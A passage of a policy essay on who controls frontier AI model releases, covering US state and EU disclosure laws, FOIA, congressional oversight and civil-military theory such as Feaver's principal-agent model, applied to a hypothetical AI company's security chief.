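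By contrast, Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence. The company had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, in wording that the company conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

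In June, Commerce acted first and Anthropic then had to negotiate. Under the draft, officials would first have had to bring Amazon's findings to a judge, and Anthropic could have answered that weaker public models produced the same results. The government would probably have lost on the evidence made public.

Critics have good reason to worry about the word "imminent", because a model that helps people design a pathogen may be very dangerous months before anyone tries to use it that way, and by then a company may have published the weights. The standard could also be weaker than it looks. If judges treated a classified NSA assessment as the D.C. Circuit treated Hegseth's decision, they would ask only whether the fear was reasonable, and the company might never see the evidence. Much would depend on whether the law let a lawyer with a security clearance challenge that evidence for the company.

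### What companies have to disclose

Some state and European laws require companies to explain their safety decisions, but none requires them to reveal who asked for a delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send that office regular summaries of the risks of internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's records law.

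The law lets a company redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why, so that readers can at least see where something is missing.

The definitions in SB 53 create less visible gaps. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company can let CAISI or the NSA test a model for months without publishing a report. If officials then persuade the company never to release the model, no report is due. The definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes lawful federal government activity, so a developer need not assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, but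 a state law can't protect someone who reveals classified information.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban, so the act is now a disclosure law.

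The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Those that have signed the accompanying code of practice also give the office a safety report on each new model. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine companies that refuse. The office keeps most of what it receives confidential.

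The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers a chatbot sold to both the public and an army, but not a separate version built only for the army. A company that made its military version refuse fewer requests would therefore not have to tell European regulators about it.

### Forcing documents into the open

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency is supposed to answer within 20 working days, but it may withhold classified information, confidential business information and much of its internal deliberation. These exemptions cover a large share of what a security agency and an AI company would discuss before a launch.

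With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept sued to obtain the Pentagon's AI contracts and reported on them in September 2026, about fourteen months after the companies had signed. By then the department had dropped one supplier and signed classified agreements with others. The disclosure came more than a year too late for the public to object to the terms before the Pentagon started using the models.

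The redactions covered some of the parts most relevant to oversight, including OpenAI's "System Oversight" section. The suit still exposed the request for minimal refusals, which is the best evidence of an attempt to change a model's safeguards. Both sides say the document containing that request was a draft released by mistake.

The act also applies only to agencies. It does not cover a memo from OpenAI's security chief to Sam Altman, or the board minutes and launch plans that could prove influence, unless somebody sends a copy to the government.

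Lawsuits over a government decision can produce better evidence sooner. To defend the designation, the government had to file the record behind it, including Michael's memo and his emails with Amodei. It put the entire record on the court's public docket, so some of these papers became public within weeks of the events they describe.

### Readers with clearances

Some officials outside the Pentagon and the NSA can see what those agencies withhold from the public. Congress's intelligence committees can receive classified briefings, and its armed services committees oversee the Pentagon's contracts. These committees could ask for the hacking threshold, the secret testing framework, the list of customers officials cleared, and the unredacted contracts.

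Congressional committees do not always scrutinize the information they can get. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to tell them which milder measures he considered and why those would not work. Lin found that Hegseth had sent six identical notices with no such discussion, and the committees did not ask for more. A committee's majority usually decides whether to issue a subpoena, so when the president's party holds the majority, it can leave a question unanswered. Individual members can write to officials, but officials do not have to reply in full.

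Each large department also has an inspector general, who can demand almost any of its records and interview its staff. The Pentagon's inspector general could examine why Michael wrote the risk assessment, and the Commerce Department's could establish whether an NSA finding led to the June order. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry that involves intelligence or military plans, but must tell Congress why. Inspectors general also depend on the president for their jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate anyone.

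No inspector general is publicly known to have examined how officials influenced the release of a model.

### Before a release and after it

Most of these checks work slowly, and a company usually makes its release decision within weeks.

| Check | What it can do before a release | What it can do only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Suspend a written order or a punishment, if a company sues and can afford to wait | Decide whether officials acted lawfully, and make them produce their records |
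| Congress | Set the evidence, deadlines and appeals that officials must respect | Question officials about a particular model |
| California and New York | Make a company publish its general rules in advance | Fine a company for a false or missing report |
| European Union | Demand documents and a safety report | Ask a company to restrict or withdraw the model |
| Freedom of information | Very little | Reveal contracts and some correspondence, often a year or more later |
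| Committees and inspectors general | Read classified test results, if somebody tells them a decision is coming | Reconstruct who asked for what |

Lin's first injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a case of that size. If Anthropic had sued on the day Commerce suspended Fable and a judge had ruled just as quickly, the ruling would have come only one day before the government lifted the controls. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 would have been even harder to challenge, because it lasted only about twelve days and OpenAI had agreed to the government's request, so there was no order for a judge to strike down.

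## Who should have the last word, and does civil-military theory apply to a company?

A judge can decide whether an official acted lawfully, but that doesn't settle who should make the decision. Political scientists and sociologists have long argued about the same question in the armed forces. Peter Feaver, of Duke University, calls it the civil-military problematique. A country needs armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask, but obedient enough to do only what civilians allow. Bruneau and Croissant, in *Civil-Military Relations*, quote his shorter version, that people want protection by the military and protection from it. An AI company has a mild form of this problem, because it needs security staff who can stop a foreign intelligence service but doesn't want them to run the company.

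### Separate the officers or make them more like civilians?

Most of the debate starts from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which distinguishes two kinds of civilian control. Under subjective control, a civilian group such as a party or a social class aligns officers with its interests and values. Under objective control, civilians decide whether to fight and for what purpose, officers plan and run operations, and neither interferes in the other's work. Classics of Strategy's *Book: The Soldier and the State* describes objective control as a bargain in which officers get autonomy in return for obedience. Huntington preferred it because he thought it made the armed forces politically weak but strong in battle.

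At Larch, objective control would mean that the security team designs the hacking tests and the chief executive sets the launch date. That is sensible for patches and passwords, but it doesn't work for capability thresholds. A rule that holds back any model scoring above 60% involves both a technical judgement about hacking and a decision about how much risk and lost revenue to accept, so neither the security team nor the chief executive can write it without doing some of the other's work.

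Armies have the same difficulty. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks, 2020) describes President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, in which General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops. Military leaders seem to have played down the political obstacles to their plan. McChrystal later explained that the war was the civilians' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", needed the troops to reach his objectives. A security chief who reported only that a model was dangerous, and left others to consider the drawbacks of delay, would be following Huntington's rule but giving the chief executive poor advice.

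Huntington's theory has other weaknesses. *Agency Theory*, an essay on civil-military relations in Africa, points out that explaining obedience by professionalism is close to circular, because Huntington defined a professional officer partly as one who obeys civilians. He also expected that the United States could not keep up the forces it needed for the Cold War unless it became a more conservative society, but it became more liberal and still prevailed. Atkinson (2023) notes that Huntington begins his book by asking officers to obey any lawful government and ends it by hoping that civilians will adopt military values. A company's researchers could similarly adopt its security team's values and come to see every model as a weapon, even if that team had never disobeyed anyone.

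The sociologist Morris Janowitz, in *The Professional Soldier* (1960), thought that soldiers could no longer live apart from politics because the line between war and peace had blurred. He wanted a "constabulary" force, always ready but committed to using as little force as possible, whose officers understood politics and shared many of their society's values. A company could apply this by having security staff work for a time in its product and research teams. But an AI company's values are not the same as society's, and a security chief who absorbed its enthusiasm for launches would be easy to control but of little use. Feaver adds that Janowitz, like Huntington, ultimately relies on officers choosing to obey.

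Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) argues that civilians should stay involved in a war after setting its goals. Cohen studied four wartime leaders, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals about details. He called the relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the civilian may ask about anything and has the final say. Civilians need this role because events in war keep changing what is possible, and therefore what is worth attempting.

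Cohen's advice suits a release decision better than Huntington's. Following it, Larch's chief executive would ask how many attempts the model had at each hacking task, what last year's model scored, and what defenders could do with six extra weeks. She could then launch anyway. But Cohen chose four unusually able leaders, so his book is weak evidence about what happens when a mediocre leader interferes. His method also requires the leader and the experts to see the same evidence, which would not be possible if the tests were classified and the chief executive had no clearance.

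Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, argue that even generals and admirals, who support civilian control in principle, have given little thought to how it works. Executives at a ten-year-old software company are unlikely to have thought about it more.

### The garrison state and the power elite

Huntington, Janowitz and Cohen wrote about how civilians can control soldiers. Other writers worried that soldiers and civilians might come to want the same things.

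Harold Lasswell's article *The Garrison State* (1941) described a possible future in which "specialists on violence" replace businesspeople as the most powerful group. He argued that once bombers could reach any city, everyone would share the danger that only soldiers had faced before, and people would accept military priorities in factories, schools and newspapers. Elections and parliaments might survive but would matter less. Lasswell thought this outcome was probable but that people could still prevent it.

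AI that finds flaws in software spreads danger in a similar way, because a hospital's computers are as exposed as an army's. If Lasswell is right, we would expect security specialists to take over decisions that executives used to make. The evidence is mixed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads the administration's AI policy, but he is a lawyer who used to regulate the stock market. The officials whose role in deciding on the June 2026 suspension is best documented mostly held political and economic posts.

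The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a few people at the top of large companies, the armed forces and the executive branch made America's most important decisions. He thought they could do this without conspiring because they had similar backgrounds, moved between one another's institutions and had come to see world affairs in military terms. Nakasone's career and the technology executives who joined the Army Reserve fit this description well.

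In 1958 the political scientist Robert Dahl objected that to prove a ruling elite exists, one has to find decisions on which it disagreed with others and show that it usually won, rather than just list its members. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with Mills's theory, since one part of the supposed elite tried to punish another. Mills could have answered that both sides wanted Claude on military networks and disagreed only about two exceptions.

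President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave the best-known warning in his farewell address on 17 January 1961. The United States had acquired a large permanent army and arms industry, and he thought it needed both. But he told Americans to guard against unwarranted influence by this "military-industrial complex", "whether sought or unsought". In a less quoted passage, he also warned that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy.

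Eisenhower's words "or unsought" also cover a developer that guesses what the Pentagon wants, and his second warning applies to officials who rely on AI companies to forecast the next models. He gave no way to measure either danger, so his speech is more useful for deciding where to look than for determining whether anything is wrong.

### Feaver's model of working and shirking

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) explains obedience through incentives more than character. It adapts principal-agent theory, which economists developed for cases where one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to do something the principal lacks the time or knowledge to do. A car owner, for example, can't easily judge beforehand whether a mechanic is any good (a problem economists call adverse selection) or afterwards whether the repairs were necessary (moral hazard).

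In Feaver's version, elected civilians are the principal and the armed forces are the agent. An agent who does what the principal wants is "working", and one who pursues other aims is "shirking", however hard they work. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* counts foot-dragging and leaks to the press as shirking. Exaggerating what an unwelcome mission would cost is also shirking. Feaver writes, "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." Officers who manoeuvre civilians into a policy are therefore shirking even if the policy is wise, because the choice wasn't theirs to make.

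The two sides move in turn:

1. Civilians decide how closely to watch. They can rely on outsiders such as journalists to raise the alarm, order regular audits, or take the task away altogether. Close watching costs more, so they do less of it when it is expensive.
2. The military decides whether to work or shirk. It cares about policy, its honour and its freedom from interference.
3. If civilians discover shirking, they decide whether to punish it, for example with a budget cut, a public rebuke or a forced retirement.

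A president may be too weak to dismiss a popular general, so Feaver did not assume, as economists usually had, that punishment follows automatically. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares two cases. Harry Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur for publicly opposing his policy in the Korean War, while Colin Powell kept his post after helping to defeat Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the military.

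In a simplified form, an agent complies when

*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the principal detects shirking, *q* is the chance of punishment once that happens, *C* is what the punishment would cost the agent, and *G* is what the agent would gain by shirking. If punishment is certain, *q* is 1 and drops out.

Suppose Larch's security chief wants a delay that the chief executive doesn't. The security chief could get it by choosing test settings that make the model look more dangerous than it is. The delay is worth $100,000 to the security chief, and losing their job would cost them $500,000, so they will run the test honestly if the chance of detection is above 20%. Larch has a second team that repeats some of the tests, which raises the chance to 40%. The expected punishment is then $200,000, which is more than the delay is worth, so the security chief will run the test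 honestly.

Now suppose a government agency supplies better tasks, but they are classified, and only the security chief and a deputy may see them. The second team can't repeat the tests, so the chance of detection falls to 5% and the expected punishment to $25,000, a quarter of the gain. Larch could not easily make up for this with a harsher penalty, because it would have to cost the security chief more than $2 million.

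Prestige, like secrecy, weakens deterrence. If the second team can still repeat the tests but the security chief is a famous retired general whom the chief executive would dare to dismiss only half the time, the expected punishment falls from $200,000 to $100,000. It no longer deters because it only equals the gain.

Honour has the opposite effect. If cheating would trouble the security chief as much as losing $90,000, the net gain is only $10,000, and even a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Huntington and Janowitz fit into Feaver's model here, because professional pride and shared values both reduce what an agent gains by shirking.

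The chief executive also has to decide whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose an unnecessary delay costs Larch $12 million and repeating the open tests costs $200,000. She should pay for the repeat tests. A second team with clearances and secure rooms might cost $15 million, so accepting the distortion would be cheaper for a single launch, but the team would be worth the money over two.

Feaver himself remarked that classification "vastly eases the task" of an agent with inconvenient information to hide (quoted in Friend and Weiner's *Principals with Agency*, 2022). Harnly's *More Isn't Always Better* also lists classification among the causes of the military's advantage in information. But a president can order officials to show him a classified test, whereas a company's chief executive has no such right. Secrecy therefore weakens a company's control over its security chief much more than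 it weakens the president's control over the NSA.

### Why leaders defer even when they could check

Friend and Weiner doubt that ignorance is the main problem, because a second source of expertise did not solve it in the cases they studied, which were American policy on special forces, cyber operations and nuclear weapons. The military had a near-monopoly on knowledge about special forces. Presidents had plenty of other advisers on cyber operations and nuclear weapons, but they still ended up adopting the military's position.

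Cyber policy is the closest of these cases to AI. In 2003 the civilian Department of Homeland Security largely drafted a national strategy that focused entirely on defence and used "vulnerability" or its plural more than 100 times. Three years later, the military's Joint Staff called cyberspace a domain of war, like land, sea and air, and stressed the advantages of attacking. After spying software got into classified military systems in 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates set up Cyber Command beside the NSA and put one officer in charge of both. Around the same time, the Stuxnet program was destroying Iranian centrifuges in an attack that investigators attribute to the United States. Obama had come to office preferring defence, and several civilian agencies still opposed launching cyberattacks.

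Friend and Weiner think the most likely explanation is political. Leaders can share the blame for a bad outcome if they followed military advice, but not if they rejected it. This would apply to an AI company too. If Larch delays a launch on its security chief's advice and nothing happens, few people will complain for long. If the chief executive overrules the advice and hackers then use the model against a hospital, people will blame the chief executive for rejecting it.

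The study was limited to cases in which civilians finally sided with the military, so it shows that leaders can defer when they have other experts to consult, but not how often they do. It still gives reason to doubt that a company could solve the problem just by giving a second expert a security clearance.

Specialists can also gain influence after a decision is made. Bland (1999) notes in *Managing the 'Expert Problem' in Civil-Military Relations* that officers and defence officials carry out policy as well as advise on it, and so have to interpret it. A security team that argues for an access list and then runs it will decide hundreds of doubtful applications without asking anyone. The team may also favour the list because running it would be the team's job. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, expects an army to recommend artillery even where a cruise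 missile would be cheaper, because each service wants a larger budget. The same motive could help explain why security staff and safety researchers prefer different safeguards.

Better monitoring would not end the contest. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect commanders who are losing autonomy to bargain more over the resources a president commits to a crisis. If Larch logged every test run, its security chief could no longer slant the results but could still ask for twenty more staff before signing off.

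Donnithorne's *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to the incentives in Feaver's model. Two security chiefs with identical contracts might therefore behave differently if one had spent twenty years at the NSA and the other at a bank.

### Who answers to whom

Feaver's model applies to a company only where someone is clearly the principal and someone else the agent. Three relationships are relevant to AI releases.

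| Relationship | Principal | What the principal can do | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company employs a former official | The chief executive | Check the work, overrule it or dismiss the employee | Good, except that nobody elected the chief executive |
| A serving official wants a release changed | The president, within laws that Congress passes | Give orders, cut budgets or dismiss the official | Good inside government, but the company is not the official's superior |
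| A company supplies a model to the military | The defence department, for the contracted work | Withhold payment or end the contract | Partial, because the company may decline the work |

Former officials who take a job at a company become its employees. If Larch's chief executive hears out her security chief and launches anyway, the theory supports her, and a security chief who then leaked the test results to stop the launch would be shirking. She can also punish shirking more easily than a president can, since dismissing an executive doesn't require a political majority. Directors like Nakasone are different because they sit on the board, which supervises the chief executive and is the principal in Feaver's terms.

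However, the reason for giving civilians the last word does not apply to a company. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* traces authority from the public to the government, and then to the armed forces. Voters choose civilian leaders and can remove them, which is why those leaders may overrule generals who know more than they do. A chief executive's authority comes from company law and shareholders. That is enough to decide who gives orders inside Larch, but it doesn't give her a right to be wrong about risks to people who never bought her product.

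The analogy can reverse with serving officials, because their civilian superior is the president, not the company. Suppose the NSA's director asks Larch to delay a model and Larch refuses. If the president approved the request, the director was working and Larch was resisting an elected government, though its refusal may look like civilians standing up to the military. If the director made the request without authority, or after the president had decided against a delay, the director was shirking. Larch's refusal would then happen to support civilian control, though only the president and Congress could enforce that control.

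If Trump directed the June 2026 suspension, as a US official said, then civilian control of the military held, whatever the NSA had wanted. One can still object that the order was unfair or mistaken, but that is a complaint about how an elected government used its power.

Older civil-military theories have no obvious place for the company. FPRI's *U.S. Civil-Military Relations After 9/11* (2011) describes a bargain between the American people, the government and the armed forces, whose terms can become outdated when technology or other circumstances change. A developer that owns something the armed forces badly want is a fourth party. Feaver also limited his theory to agents who accept that the principal may punish them. Soldiers accept this when they enlist, but a company that has turned down a contract has not. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic therefore looks more like pressure on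 an outsider than discipline.

### Should elected authorities decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's argument is strong on this point. In a democracy, the government is responsible for war, and voters can replace that government. If a supplier can forbid whole classes of lawful operations, a few executives are making defence policy for a country that did not elect them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, accused Amodei of wanting "to try to personally control the US Military", in a post quoted by The Decoder. The accusation was unfair to a company that was asking for two exceptions, but the same worry would apply to a supplier that had worse motives and wanted more exceptions.

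Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how a supplier could limit military choices without formal authority or bad intentions. Besides altering or withdrawing the model, it could leave officers unable to find out why the model refused a request, and over time they might stop asking for things the model doesn't do. Wei and Shu want models to be replaceable, as Hegseth's strategy does, but they also want the state to keep the rules, the logs and the final approval in its own software. They have not tested this design. It would not remove refusals a model learned in training, so it works only if another supplier's model refuses less.

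Critics reply that calling the decision-makers "elected authorities" overstates their accountability to voters. Officials interpret what is lawful, often in secret, and most voters will never learn how the military used a model. Amodei's point that the law has fallen behind the technology also has merit, because a government can obey every statute and still do something Congress never considered.

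The Pentagon's defenders can accept all this and say that the solution is better law. A court or a new president can review a bad interpretation by officials, but citizens have no equivalent way to correct a company's terms of service. That seems right about how the armed forces use what they have bought, but it doesn't mean that any particular company has to sell to them.

### May a supplier refuse?

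People are normally free to turn down work they think is wrong, and they keep that freedom when they form a company. A supplier that states its limits before signing a contract has not deceived the buyer, who can go elsewhere. Feaver's objection to shirking concerns agents who accept a task and then secretly do something else, which is nearly the opposite of refusing openly.

A company's refusal to supply the military matters more when there are few alternatives. If one printer won't print recruitment posters, the army can find another, but if only three companies in the country can build the best models and all three refuse, they have in effect decided what the country's forces may have. The problem is worse once the forces depend on a model, because a refusal in the middle of a war could lead to deaths even if the same refusal would have been harmless a year earlier.

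A company can answer part of this objection by keeping its service running until the customer has a replacement, as Anthropic offered to do. Congress could also require companies by law to supply the government in defined emergencies, with compensation and a right of appeal. In 2026 the Pentagon found other suppliers within days, so scarcity was not a good reason to deny Anthropic a choice. It would be a stronger reason if only one supplier remained.

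The freedom to refuse protects a developer that won't sell its model for a given use, but it doesn't justify releasing a dangerous model to the public, because the risk then falls on people who haven't agreed to it. Anthropic therefore needed separate arguments for keeping two restrictions in its Pentagon contract and for keeping Fable 5 online, and the second argument depended on whether the model was safe.

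### Should legislatures set the limits?

A statute could bind both officials and suppliers. It would be public and set the same terms for every company, and Amodei and Hegseth would not have to settle national surveillance policy in a contract negotiation. Anthropic and some of its critics both want more legislation of this kind.

One objection is that legislators are the wrong people to supervise secret technical work. Zehtab, a major writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, argues that oversight of cyber and special operations belongs at the operational level, and that too much of it stops officials from using their expertise. Congress is also slow, so a law passed in response to one model might not take effect until several newer models have been released.

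Huntington raises another objection in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (reprinted in 2012). He argues that the American Constitution obstructs civilian control because it divides authority over the armed forces between the president and Congress, so officers who dislike one's answer can turn to the other. Desch (1999), in *Civilian Control of the Military*, accepts an assertive legislature as a proper check but thinks it can weaken civilian control for similar reasons. If the NSA failed to persuade the White House to lengthen its reviews of new models, it could take its case to a sympathetic congressional committee.

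But a divided government doesn't always free the agent. Harnly examined three disputes between the president and Congress over the US Air Force. The Air Force and the Obama administration wanted to retire the A-10 attack aircraft, but Congress stopped them. The Air Force and, at first, many in Congress opposed a separate Space Force, but Trump got one. The Air Force won only the third dispute, in which Congress let women fly combat missions. Harnly chose two of the cases because they seemed likely to go against the usual theory, so they show that exceptions exist but not that they are common.

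Legislators can answer the complaint about speed by setting rules for who may delay a release, for how long, on what evidence and with what right of appeal, and letting specialists apply them to each new model. That would still leave operational oversight where Zehtab wants it. The rules would go out of date more slowly than a list of banned capabilities, but a law that depends on specialists' findings also gives power to whoever makes them.

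### Does secret control of access concentrate power?

Whoever decides which organisations get a powerful model first can help friends and expose rivals, as Conner warned. The concern applies even to honest officials, because they also make mistakes, and nobody outside can point those out if the rules and the list of recipients are both secret. Secrecy disables what Feaver calls "fire alarms", the outsiders who would normally notice that something was wrong.

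The argument applies to companies as much as to governments, since Anthropic also chose the first users of Mythos Preview without a public procedure.

Supporters of secrecy can reasonably reply that attackers could use a list of organisations with early access to work out who is still unprotected. Giving everyone the model at once, the obvious way to disperse power, would also give up defenders' head start over attackers.

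The danger to unprotected organisations justifies hiding the names for a time, but not hiding who decides, the criteria or how a rejected applicant can appeal. The names could come out later, perhaps three months after a model's public launch, when attackers would learn much less from them. Officials could also report how many customers they had removed from each company's list. Delayed publication would not help a hospital attacked in the meantime, so someone with access to the list and no stake in the launch would have to check it before the partners got the model.
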